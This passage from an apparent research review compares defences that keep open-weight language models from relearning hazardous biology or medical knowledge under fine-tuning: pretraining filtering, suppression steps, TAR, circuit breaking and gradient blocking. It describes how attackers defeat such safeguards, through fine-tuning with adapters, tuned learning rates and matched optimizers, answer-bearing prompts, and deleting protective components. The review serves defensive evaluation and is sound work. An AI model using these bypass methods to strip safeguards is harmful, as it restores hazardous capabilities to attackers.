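A program first checked each document for terms on a blocklist. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

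O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. Two of the four runs changed every weight and two used LoRA adapters. They report that the filtered models resisted these attacks better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, by more than a factor of ten. The resistance to adapters is notable because TAR's biology safeguard was weakest against them.

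Filtering has an advantage in generalization because it doesn't rely on simulated attacks, which real attacks may differ from. Whatever optimizer or schedule attackers use, they have to teach the model the missing material. But how fast the model learns depends on those choices, and all four runs used the same learning rate. Qi and colleagues broke earlier safeguards by varying such settings, so four runs are weak evidence for a worst-case claim.

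The models were also weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model TAR protects. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the hazardous biology questions, compared with 70.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A stronger filtered model might learn the missing material faster from the same text because it would know more of the related biology.

Their work also shows that always choosing the longest answer on these questions scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scores 43% after an attack may have recovered some knowledge or merely learned to spot likely answers. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested their own models without showing the options.

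Filtering also protected the models against accidental damage. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the approach behind Representation Rerouting. This happened even when the developers had combined circuit breaking with adversarial training, which searched for damaging changes to the model's internal activations but not to its weights.

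A filtered model can still use information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences they tested resisted fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. Filtering therefore offers little protection when the hazardous material is easy to find, though in that case a person could also read it without the model.

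Teaching the model false information did not strengthen the filter. When O'Brien and colleagues added altered biology documents to the last stage of training, the filtered models often scored higher on the hazardous questions.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a more successful way to go beyond filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained four models from scratch. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This added about 2% to the computation.

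They measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on PubMed medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They searched for the learning rate that reached this level fastest. The table gives the number of tokens needed, in millions. They applied RMU, an existing method that removes knowledge after pretraining, to the filtered model.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression relative to filtering alone |
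|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

The ratios grow quickly with model size, but the token counts are small. At 40,960 tokens per step, 2.09 million tokens is 51 steps. Every model reached the target within the attack budget. The trend also comes from only one pretraining run per size, in models much smaller than those people usually download, so it may not continue at larger sizes.

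Filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, mainly because the two studies define success differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style. When they reached the PubMed target, neither the filtered model with 521 million weights nor the model with suppression had fully recovered the medical knowledge. The filtered model gave each token of the correct answers to medical questions only about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model gave, and the model with suppression gave about a tenth.

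Glarou and Jaggi also found that an attack works better when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining. They pretrained their main models with Muon, a newer optimizer, and fine-tuning those models with AdamW was slower. They therefore attacked each model with the optimizer used to pretrain it. Testing only with AdamW would have overstated the resistance of the Muon models.

An unfamiliar optimizer therefore does not always make an attack stronger. TAR's result with Adadelta seems to conflict with this, but Adadelta differed from the optimizers in the simulated attacks, while the new optimizer here differed from the one used in pretraining. Someone testing a safeguard has to consider both differences. Glarou and Jaggi suggest using different optimizers for pretraining and suppression, but have not tested whether this increases resistance.

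Another experiment shows that a model's behaviour before an attack can be a misleading measure of its resistance. When pretraining and suppression shared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, the smallest model looked much worse at medicine, with a loss on PubMed 11 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.5 when the averages were separate. Nearly all of this difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the two versions were about equally resistant.

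Glarou and Jaggi got their best results by raising the loss on medical text, which worked better than maximising entropy. TAR's developers had found that maximising entropy worked better. Ordinary pretraining between suppression steps may prevent the instability that makes raising the loss risky in TAR, but no experiment has isolated the reason for the difference.

### Comparing the two approaches

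No direct comparison settles whether these methods beat training against simulated attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it damaged the model and resisted fine-tuning poorly. Glarou and Jaggi leave a comparison with TAR to future work. Hossain and colleagues note that studies in this field use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, so comparing step counts across papers means little. A fair test would protect the same model with each method, keep the loss of ordinary ability equal, and let the attacker search over optimizers, learning rates and adapters.

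The methods also suit different developers. Filtering and suppression have to happen during pretraining, so they can't protect a model that has already been trained. They also target knowledge, and a model that lacks one body of knowledge could still fulfil many other harmful requests. TAR, PATCHER and AntiDote can start from a finished model, and all three can protect refusals.

Some methods restrict how the model is released instead of simulating attacks. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) insert a component that blocks the gradients from harmful examples, so fine-tuning on those examples barely changes the earlier layers. In their tests, the rate of harmful answers stayed close to its level before fine-tuning. But they assume the provider can protect this component, and they exclude attackers who delete or bypass it, which anyone who downloads a fully open model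 can do.
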